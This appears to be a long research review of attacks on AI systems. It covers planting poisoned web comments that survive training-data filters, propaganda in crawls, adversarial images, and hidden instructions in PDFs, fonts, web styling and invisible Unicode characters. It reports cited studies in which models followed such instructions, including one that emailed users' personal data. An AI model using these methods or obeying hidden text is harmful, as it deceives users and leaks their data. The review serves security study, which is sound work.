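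$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured}).$$

They scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl for comment sections. In saved copies of the pages that had them, they replaced real comments with planted question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the edited copies through the extraction and filtering software that Olmo 3's developers had published.

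| Stage | Share that passes | Left from 1 million crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page scores high enough for quality | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The last three stages together let through 5.5% of pages, and the whole chain lets through about 0.13%. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, so the planted text made only a modest difference. The filters score whole pages, and a short comment does little to change the score. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise its comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones got through, but the survival rate did not improve significantly. The filters don't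 check facts, and a comment stating that gravity does not exist in Australia passed.

Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents, the number that was enough for a gibberish backdoor in earlier experiments. They divide 250 by 0.13% to get this figure, and allow for a range of 100,000 to a million. But this calculation counts every crawled page as an attempt, including the 97% with no comments, and an attacker can see that a page has no comment form and skip it. On a page with comments, the chance of success is 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 4%, so 250 successes would take about 6,300 comments.

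The real number may be higher. In a separate scan, only 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. Some sites also hold comments for approval or block automated posting, and a saved page doesn't show this. Even when a comment is posted, it is collected only if the crawler returns to the page afterward.

The length of the comments matters more. A planted comment has about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 12,500 tokens of poison, far short of the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Matching that total would take 8,400 surviving comments, which means posting about 210,000. Spam software could plausibly post that many, but it would be much more work than posting 6,300. Longer comments would reduce the number needed, if they survived equally well.

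### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, although buying advertisements looks like an easier way to put text on thousands of strangers' pages. About 93% of the slots were empty, because a script normally fetches the advertisement when a visitor opens the page, and Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but usually with a frame from another website, whose text does not become part of the page. The little text they could extract consisted of code fragments and Google's own suggested links, none of it written by an advertiser.

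The same technical detail seems to have kept a propaganda campaign's articles out of Common Crawl by accident. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked for articles from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other names. The firms' websites load articles with scripts, and the Common Crawl copies that DFRLab checked contained no article text. Press releases on some of the same sites loaded without scripts, and Common Crawl archived those normally.

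Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had passed the filters by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, while claims that one product was better than another survived in 65.3%. For the attack meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, 70% of the harmful answers survived, but only 6.7% of the trigger strings.

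Rewriting therefore defends fairly well against the gibberish attack behind the 250-document figure, but poorly against ordinary lies. Nobody in these studies rewrote the declarations that Hu and colleagues used. Those might survive rewriting better than gibberish does, because they are fluent prose.

### Does a larger model keep more of the poison?

Graf and colleagues also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on poisoned web text, to see whether planted opinions last. The poison favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped. This table shows how many percentage points higher this rate was than in a clean model when the poison imitated chat transcripts and made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

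| Parameters | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

All the models learned the bias about equally well, but fine-tuning on clean conversations removed more of it from the larger ones. Poison without question-and-answer labels is harder for a filter to recognise, but it left no measurable bias in the largest model.

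This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, whose backdoor got much stronger as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

Small models may be bad at reproducing Hu and colleagues' exact command. Preferring Boeing doesn't require exact reproduction, and even the smallest model showed that preference. A preference without a trigger also affects answers to ordinary questions, so clean post-training has more opportunity to change it.

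Graf and colleagues' poison was also much less varied. They used 40 short texts per run, while Hu and colleagues used about half a million different documents. At the highest poison rate, each of the 40 texts must have appeared roughly 20,000 times in the largest model's training data. A model that has memorised 40 exchanges may easily lose the behaviour when it learns a new chat format. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Hu and colleagues report that success also rose with model size when their poison consisted of mock conversations, though it stayed very low.

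Post-training could matter just as much. Hu and colleagues trained their agents on commands, which elicited the planted command. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned on general chat and safety data, none of which required praising Boeing.

Finally, the size ranges barely overlap, since only the two largest models in the table are as big as Hu and colleagues' smallest. The larger of those two kept slightly more bias from chat-style poison at all three poison rates that Graf and colleagues tried, but the differences are small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues, whose attack on product preferences Graf and colleagues adapted, saw no clear effect of size in models of up to 7 billion parameters, except that larger ones were more vulnerable to the prompt-repeating attack.

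Larger models are probably better at retaining complicated backdoors, and there is no good evidence that size protects models above about a billion parameters from planted opinions. I think it would be premature to conclude more than that. A fairer test would train the same models on both kinds of poison, with the same post-training.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a well-documented case in which someone may be trying to plant text in the training data of real models. Its websites, about 150 in all, republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year, yet one of its main English sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. Many researchers suspect that the articles are meant for crawlers and chatbots.

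*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports a test of ten chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard asked each chatbot three questions about each of 15 false claims that the network had spread: one neutral, one that assumed the claim was true, and one designed to elicit misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and the rest did neither. An answer that repeated a claim but urged caution counted as repeating it.

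The audit can't separate what the chatbots learned in training from what they found by searching the web, although the report discusses both. Search must explain some of the answers, because one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, and the report came out two weeks later, on 6 March. That is far too little time for the article to have been crawled, filtered and used in training. In all, 56 answers linked to the network's articles, which also suggests search.

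Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, challenged the result. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, mostly while disputing the claim or calling it unverified. All 34 answers that cited Pravda came from NewsGuard's questions or from very specific ones that the team had based on Pravda stories. Broad questions about well-known falsehoods produced none. They conclude that the main cause is *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever exists.

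This is good evidence that people asking ordinary questions seldom encounter the network. It is weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because filling a data void is a sensible way to manipulate a search engine. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but argue that Pravda's sites copy pro-Kremlin material whether or not other media have covered the subject. Their audit doesn't test training separately either, because they used the chatbots' normal web interfaces and counting citations mainly measures search. A data void would also help an attacker in training, because there would be fewer honest pages to dilute the false claim.

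Later audits fit the idea that results depend heavily on the questions asked. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose subjects with known gaps in coverage and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims in about 70% of answers on contested topics. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), a larger, automated audit, found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, especially for general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

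The most direct evidence on training data comes from DFRLab, which found that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's main English site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. These are a tiny part of the archive, which adds about 2 billion items with each release, and they would still have to pass developers' filters. DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned the articles because the large base model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, had a training cutoff of December 2023, before most of them existed.

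It tested older propaganda instead, by giving the model the opening of an article and letting it continue. The model reproduced a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. The article was about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising the wording.

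The RT article shows that propaganda can get through a major developer's filters, but nobody has yet shown that the Pravda network's articles changed what a model says when it isn't searching the web. DFRLab says propaganda has already compromised training data, and cites the 250-document result as a reason for alarm. That result was for a secret trigger, whereas Pravda's claims about the war compete with a great deal of other reporting.

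## Experiments on what models see and people do not

Someone who opened a planted comment or a Pravda article would read the same words as the model, but people overlook the changes that affect the model in an adversarial perturbation. Theory explains how thousands of these tiny changes can add up to a large effect, but not whether they exploit accidental flaws in one network or real patterns in photographs that networks use and people don't.

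### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many perturbations exploit real patterns. They define a *feature* as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. Suppose that there are two classes, with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is *$\rho$-useful*, for some $\rho > 0$, if

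$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho,$$

which means that its sign tends to match the label. (This $\rho$ has nothing to do with the poisoned share of a dataset.) A useful feature is *$\gamma$-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still tends to match the label when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$ for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

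A *non-robust feature* is useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can cancel or reverse it. For example, suppose a faint texture has an average $y \cdot f(x)$ of 0.3, and the attacker can move it by 0.5 in either direction. In the worst case the average falls to −0.2, and the texture indicates the wrong class. If the outline of the animal has an average of 0.8 and the attacker can move it by only 0.1, the average stays at 0.7 or above. Ordinary training uses both features, because any feature that helps predict the label lowers the loss.

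To test whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 training images and an ordinary network that classified them well. They perturbed each image until the network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabeled the image with that wrong label. The perturbations had a length of at most 0.5, or about two brightness steps out of 255 if spread evenly over the image's 3,072 color values. To a person, the new training set looked like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The team then trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on unaltered test images with their true labels.

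| Training set | Accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test set |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Perturbed images, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Perturbed images, each class given the next class's label | 43.7% |

The lowest of these results, 43.7%, is the most convincing, because in that version every dog was labeled "frog", every cat was labeled "deer", and so on. A network that learned only from what people can see would call dogs frogs and score close to zero on the normal test, and guessing would score 10%. The new network must therefore have learned something from the perturbations that also helps to identify real frogs.

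With random labels, a perturbation towards "frog" might make an image very slightly but visibly frog-like, and a network could learn from that. Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement suggesting that this effect is small. With shifted labels, any visible trace of a frog would also have to compete with a whole visible dog that points to the wrong answer.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to remove non-robust features by rebuilding the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. It classified 21.9% of test images correctly under attack, while a network trained on the original images got none right. Part of the vulnerability therefore comes from the data rather than the training method.

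It's less clear why people don't use these features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that our eyesight may not be sharp enough, or that we can't take in fine patterns spread over a whole image.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied with perturbations that fool a network without containing any useful pattern. The usual attack changes an image $x$ to lower the loss of the target network $f$ on the wrong label. Nakkiran added a second term, using ten other networks $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ trained on the same data:

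$$L(f, x', y_{\text{wrong}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y_{\text{true}}).$$

The altered image $x'$ must fool the target network while the other ten still classify it correctly. A pattern that belonged to the wrong class would also mislead the other ten, so the search avoids such patterns. This table compares the two attacks with changes of up to 8/255.

| | Usual attack | Nakkiran's attack |
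|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Has the same effect on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on normal test images after training on the relabelled set | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Agreement with the shifted labels after the same training | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The last two rows repeat the experiment with shifted labels. With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned to call dogs frogs, as a person would from the same images.

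Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. The images were all black or all white, with a little noise, and 10% had the wrong label. Sorting them by overall brightness would still work after changes of up to 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels was so overfitted that a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image.

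Ilyas and colleagues responded that they had never meant to say that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their claim that such features exist and cause some of the vulnerability still holds, and so does the practical conclusion that fixing flaws in networks won't be enough to remove it. The claim in their title doesn't hold in general. How much a network relies on the hidden signal also depends on the perturbation. When Nakkiran repeated the usual attack, the visible content had more influence than the hidden signal (40.4% against 23.7%), but when the size of the perturbation was measured differently, the hidden signal had slightly more.

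Both sides agree that the perturbations that transfer to other networks are also the ones from which a network can learn useful features. An attacker who can't inspect the target has to develop the attack on another model and rely on it transferring, so these features are the ones to exploit.

Nakkiran also pointed out that the relabelling result implies a form of data poisoning. If an attacker perturbs every training image but leaves the correct labels in place, the network should learn to give shifted labels to normal images about 44% of the time, calling cats birds and dogs deer. A reviewer would see only ordinary pictures with correct labels. But the attacker would have to alter the whole training set, far more than anyone could by buying a few expired domains.

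### Tests on people

If some perturbations contain real patterns, people might respond to them slightly too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed pictures to 38 people for about 70 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random pattern, and asked them to choose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, after giving the networks an added layer that imitated the blur at the edge of human vision. The changes were as large as 32 brightness steps, four times the usual limit, and were visible on the screen.

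People made more mistakes on these pictures than on pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down, which adds just as much noise but no longer lines up with the image. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the label the attacker was aiming for more than half the time.

The short viewing time makes these results hard to apply to normal life, and large perturbations can simply hide details. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that people with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs still made slightly more errors with the adversarial perturbation than with the flipped one (13.5% against 8.9%).

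This team, mostly from Google, therefore designed experiments with smaller changes and no time limit. In the clearest one, 389 people saw two almost identical copies of a picture, such as an omelette. One copy had been perturbed so that networks classified it as a cat, and the other so that they classified it as a truck. In some blocks of trials people chose the more cat-like copy, and in others the more truck-like one. The obvious content couldn't help them choose, since both copies showed the same omelette. A general preference for the sharper or less distorted copy couldn't explain the results either, because the same pair was used with both questions.

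The perturbations changed each number by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps. At 2 steps, 52% of people's choices matched the choice expected from the networks, where chance is 50%. The effect was statistically reliable and grew with the size of the perturbation. Over all four sizes, people were about 5 to 7 percentage points above chance. A network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations picked the expected copy 85.3% of the time at 2 steps.

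A 52% rate would result if the perturbation decided 4 of every 100 choices and people guessed the other 96. By the same calculation, it decided about 71 of every 100 for the network. People and networks differ more when the choice isn't forced. A network calls the altered omelette a cat, while people call it an omelette, and they made few errors in naming single pictures even at 16 steps. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. So people and networks are both somewhat sensitive to the same patterns, but the visible object influences people much more than the patterns do.

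Earlier studies disagreed about how much people and networks have in common. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the label a machine would give to an adversarial image, even when the image looked like television static. But Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and machines fell almost to chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. They think people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Predicting a machine's label is also different from agreeing with it, since people can guess that a machine will label yellow and black stripes a school bus without thinking that the stripes look like one.

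### Multimodal language models

Most of this research used classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels. A *multimodal language model* (MLLM) takes images along with text and can describe the images, answer questions about them or act on them. The leading MLLMs are closed, meaning their developers keep the parameters secret, so an outsider can't calculate which changes to an image would fool them. Attackers instead use open models as stand-ins. They adjust a source picture, say of a panda, until the open models' internal representation of it resembles that of a target picture, say of a dog. They then send the adjusted picture to the closed model.

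Altered pictures often fool models. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and an altered picture of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. The researchers uploaded the pictures through the browser pages that ordinary users see. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested newer models, using 1,000 pairs of source and target pictures for each. The attacks had an average success rate of 66.7% across three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

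These rates depend heavily on what counts as success. The models answer in free text, so researchers score how closely an answer matches the target picture and count scores above a chosen threshold as successes. At a strict threshold of 0.9 on a scale up to 1, the attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded 3.3% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 12.1% on Claude Opus 4.6. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. The two attacks differ, but the definition of success probably explains much of the gap. It seems that attackers can often push a description towards the target, but can seldom make the model describe the altered picture as fully as it would describe the target itself.

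Letting a model reason before it answers didn't help much. At the strict threshold, the attack's success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 was 15.0% with reasoning turned on, slightly higher than without it. Against GPT-5.4, it fell only from 3.8% to 3.3% with reasoning. This makes sense if the error happens when the model turns the image into numbers, because later reasoning starts from the wrong description.

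A wrong description can do harm on its own, for example if an insurer's software checks photographs of damaged cars. An attacker can do more with an agent, because an image can also contain instructions. This form of indirect prompt injection has two main methods. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) describes writing real words into a picture and adjusting the font, colour and placement until a person can hardly see them but the model still reads them as text. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) also covers perturbations with no legible words, which act directly on the model's internal representation of the image. An attacker computes these with full access to an open model and can then try them on a closed one. Other attackers exploit the software that shrinks large images before the model receives them.

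### How robust the best classifiers are

Defenders have made the most measurable progress on small image classifiers. RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 networks by robust accuracy against changes of up to 8/255.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Highest-ranked network, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

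An attacker can therefore still fool the best network on more than a quarter of test images. Its training used 300 million synthetic images as well as the real ones. Two years later, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published in June 2026, still listed it first. Another network scored 75.28% on the leaderboard's standard attacks, but an attack adapted to its defence cut its score to 73.10%.

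Robustness also makes classifiers less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that robust CIFAR-10 networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on these images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Non-robust features would explain part of this gap, because a network that has to ignore them loses information that helps on normal images. The gap is larger on ImageNet, which has bigger, more varied photographs. The ten most robust ImageNet networks were 13 points behind the best ordinary one, although the attacker could change each number in an image by only half as much as on CIFAR-10.

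### Mistakes on unaltered pictures

Models also misread pictures that nobody has tampered with. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question shows a group of coffee mugs, and the model has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. A language model sorted the wrong answers into categories, and 73% were visual perception errors. The two most common kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). When a second language model from another company did the sorting, the share of visual perception errors was 72%.

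The 73% doesn't show that current models see badly in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, and 58% of the questions came with an image. The best model answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. Individual people, who had no calculator or other tools, got 90.8% on the subset they tried. So the leading models make fewer mistakes than a person would, but different ones. On a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures, while the models did the reverse. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions, also found that models are consistently weak at visual tasks that people find easy.

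Reasoning helped little with vision here too. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four variants, asked each variant four times, and checked whether a model got every answer right. When they reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, this score fell by 42.4 points on mathematics and procedures, but only 3.1 points on vision.

Different companies' models often failed on the same picture. In one set of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong at least once. For that variant, 78 of 108 answers were wrong, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three variants combined. This resembles the way perturbations transfer between models, though the cause may be different. A simpler attack may therefore be possible, though the benchmark didn't test it. Someone could collect ordinary pictures that a cheap model misreads and try them on a more expensive one,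 and a defence would have no perturbation to detect.

### Attackers who can make visible changes

The 8/255 limit is a convenience that lets researchers compare defences under the same conditions. RobustBench says that it started with small changes because they are the most studied. Real attackers have no such limit and can put a sticker on a road sign, print words on a T-shirt or upload a completely new picture. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the definition of an adversarial example requires it to cause a mistake but not to be imperceptible.

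Often, the image only has to avoid suspicion. If an agent compares thousands of product photographs for a shopper, no person will look at most of them, and a seller can add text of any size. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) uses a threat model closer to this. The attacker controls one image but not the user's request or the system's instructions, and knows nothing about the model's parameters. The image should ideally look plausible for the task, but it doesn't have to resemble a particular original. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

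Attackers in the standard tests also have advantages that real ones lack, because they know every parameter of the network and can set each pixel exactly. Someone who prints a picture for a camera to photograph has to allow for lighting, angle and compression. A deployed system could therefore do better or worse than 73.71%. MultiRobustBench broadens the test to nine kinds of change, including recolouring and stretching, at 20 strengths each, but it still leaves out stickers and written instructions.

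Malicious written instructions are easier to see than to recognise as malicious. A delivery robot has to obey real detour signs, so its developers can't train it to ignore all text. The robot and a passer-by may both be able to read a fake sign but have no way to tell who put it there.

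## Tests of files and characters that are read differently by software

When a person and a model open the same PDF, web page or photograph, they often get different versions of it. The person sees a *rendered* version, which a program draws on the screen. The model usually gets the output of a separate extraction program, or a smaller copy of the image. If an attacker can make the two versions differ, the attack can work even when the model reads its own version correctly.

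### Two versions of one PDF

A PDF page is a list of drawing commands, such as choosing a font, moving to a position and drawing the characters with certain codes. A viewer carries out these commands to produce a picture, while an extraction program goes through them to collect the characters. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) explains that the PDF standard doesn't require the picture and the extracted text to match. Keeping the text separate from the picture lets people search documents with unusual fonts and lets screen readers read them aloud. The standard was written before people gave PDFs to language models.

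Liu and Ming looked for places where the visible page and the extracted text can differ, and confirmed 25 such gaps in four groups.

| Group | Number of gaps | Example: visible on the page | Example: extracted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced text | 3 | SAFE | FRAUD |
| Hidden text | 11 | Nothing | A whole paragraph |
| Changed reading order | 3 | A B C D E F | A C E B D F |
| Ambiguous font data | 8 | ABC | CAB |

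The ways of hiding text include white letters on a white page, letters too small to see, and text placed beyond the edge of the page or under a solid rectangle. The other 14 gaps involve no hidden text, so a filter for hidden text has nothing to remove.

The two researchers ran one-page test files through 16 PDF programs. Adobe Acrobat left the fewest of the 25 gaps open, at 9, and PDFium, which Google Chrome uses, left the most, at 22.

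### False text in the model's answers

Liu and Ming then sent documents to seven commercial AI services through their APIs. The planted text made false claims but contained no instructions. For example, the page might show one answer to a question while the extracted text contained another, and the attack succeeded if the model gave the answer from the extracted text. They counted a gap as open if an attack worked in at least one of ten calls. By this measure, Gemini 3 had 12 open gaps, GPT-5.4 had 21, and the other services fell in between.

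A combination of gap, service and task counted as working if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. This threshold is generous, but it made little difference, because 161 of the 169 combinations that met it succeeded at least eight times in ten. In 1,260 control runs, which used the same documents without the trick, no model produced the attacker's claim.

The number of open gaps helps locate the fault, but it is a poor measure of danger because an attacker needs only one. The results suggest that the fault lies in the software around the model. Three Anthropic models of very different ability, running behind the same software, had exactly the same 15 gaps open. GPT-5.4 had 21 open through OpenAI's own interface but 17 through Microsoft's cloud. Running a model on your own computer doesn't avoid the problem. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for doing so, passed the planted text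 to the model for 16 and 17 of the gaps.

Some services already filter hidden text. Whole hidden paragraphs mostly had no effect on Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, presumably because its extraction software removed them. But when a document contained the code "LARK-27" followed by three invisible characters, the model's answer usually included those characters.

### Two small demonstrations

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes a small demonstration with two versions of an algebra quiz. They looked identical on the page, with five problems and an optional challenge, but the second version's text layer also contained a sixth problem, a request for the AI to identify itself, a request involving a cryptographic signature and an instruction borrowed from *The Shining*. Howard asked Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for a complete answer sheet. Both solved the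 sixth problem correctly, and neither visibly complied with the other hidden requests. Howard ran each assistant once on each version, so the demonstration can't give a failure rate.

The other small demonstration used a web page. The code of a web page, HTML, holds the text, and separate styling rules determine how it looks. Extraction programs generally keep the text and ignore the styling. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants:

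| Where Saxton put the instruction | Did it survive extraction? |
|---|---|
| A comment in the code, which browsers don't display | No |
| The alternative text of an image | No |
| A block that the styling tells browsers not to display | Yes |
| White text on a white background | Yes |
| An element one pixel in size | Yes |
| A visible note addressed to AI assistants | Yes |

One of the four surviving instructions was to tell the user that the £52 subscription was free. Saxton asked about the bins in three ways, the last through a research agent that could run commands, write files and send email. All three answers gave the right price and listed the four instructions as untrusted text, and none of the instructions was carried out. Saxton then checked for new files, tasks, emails and agents, and found none. The test covered one page on one person's home system, and Saxton doesn't rely on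 the result because the next page will have different wording.

In both demonstrations, the models rejected text that was plainly out of place, such as an order in a page about bins to email configuration files. They accepted an algebra problem in an algebra quiz. Liu and Ming's far larger set of tests fits this pattern, since their false claims looked like ordinary parts of the document and models usually accepted them. Hidden text may therefore be most dangerous when it is the same kind of content the user asked about.

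A model can recognize that text is hidden and still act on it. Claude noted on its answer sheet that the sixth problem was not on the printed page, and explained that it had included the problem for completeness.

### Fonts that display different letters

A font file contains the shapes of letters, called *glyphs*, and a table that assigns a glyph to each character code. In the common TrueType format, the table gives an offset for each run of codes, and

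$$\text{glyph number} = \text{code} + \text{offset}.$$

Changing an offset can make the code for "3" display as "a". With enough changes, a line whose codes spell out an instruction can display as harmless text. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), which tests models as reviewers of scientific papers, used this method to make hidden instructions look like a copyright notice. Unlike white text, the altered line looks normal even when selected with the mouse, though copying it elsewhere reveals the real characters.

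Xiong, Zhu and colleagues tested such fonts on models from OpenAI and Anthropic in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (*Findings of EMNLP*, 2025). The hidden text was meant to make a model repeat a company slogan or a political view to the user.

| | Slogan | Political view |
|---|---|---|
| PDF | 70.0% | 63.3% |
| Web page | 46.7% | 20.0% |

The rates appear to include repeated attempts, since the political prompts succeeded only 50% of the time at first. Repeating the hidden text within a document also raised the success rate, from 10% with one copy to as high as 50%.

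These figures mostly measure whether the models follow instructions. The altered font doesn't change the text that the model receives, so the model gets an ordinary instruction. The font matters because it keeps the user from noticing the instruction, but Xiong and colleagues didn't measure how well it does that. They list stealth as a question for future work.

They also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet access to a Gmail account and hid instructions to email personal data from the conversation to the attacker. When the instructions were worded directly, the model sent people's names in 50% of tests but never sent social security or credit card numbers. When the hidden text presented the request as something like a backup, the model sent social security numbers in 20% of tests and credit card numbers in 30%. The paper's statistical analysis found a clear effect of how sensitive the data were but not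 of the wording (p = 0.76), although the paper calls the wording decisive.

### Characters that do not display

Computers store text as numbers, and the Unicode standard assigns a number to each character. Some characters have no shape of their own and instead control how software handles the text, for example by joining two letters or allowing a line break. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file, and found 130 that left no visible trace. According to the paper, other programs may display some of them.

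The "tag" characters, an obsolete set that duplicates the letters, digits and punctuation of a basic keyboard, are the most convenient invisible characters for an attacker. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), virtually no font displays them, but several leading models have followed instructions written in them. The paper uses them defensively, to mark a teacher's assignment invisibly and catch students who paste it into a chatbot.

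In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) measured how often models respond to invisible text. Each of 30 trivia questions contained an invisible instruction to give a particular wrong answer. One version of the instruction used tag characters, and the other encoded each character in binary, with one invisible character for 0 and another for 1. In binary, the 12 characters of "Reply VIOLET" became 96 invisible ones. Graves collected 8,308 answers from five models by OpenAI and Anthropic.

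| What the model had | Share of answers that followed the invisible text |
|---|---|
| The question alone | At most 1.1% |
| A tool for running Python code | 0–11% |
| The tool and an explanation of the code | Up to 98–100% |

The tool lets a model write a short program to decode the characters. The two companies' models were also vulnerable to different encodings. With the tool and a hint about the characters, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the binary messages and almost none of the tag messages, while Claude Opus 4 followed all the tag messages and 48–68% of the binary ones. Graves suspects that their tokenizers, which split text into tokens, handle these characters differently.

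Graves put the explanation in the system prompt, which an attacker who can only edit a web page can't change, so the first two rows are the relevant ones for that attacker. The 100% result shows what a model can decode with help, and an attacker who can write to the system prompt or a tool's description has little need for invisible characters.

Removing every invisible character would prevent text from being hidden in them, but it would also damage ordinary text. Several Indian scripts and many emoji need invisible joining characters. Tag characters are now used only in the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales. Graves recommends removing tag characters and suspicious sequences of other invisible characters.

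### Look-alike letters and split words

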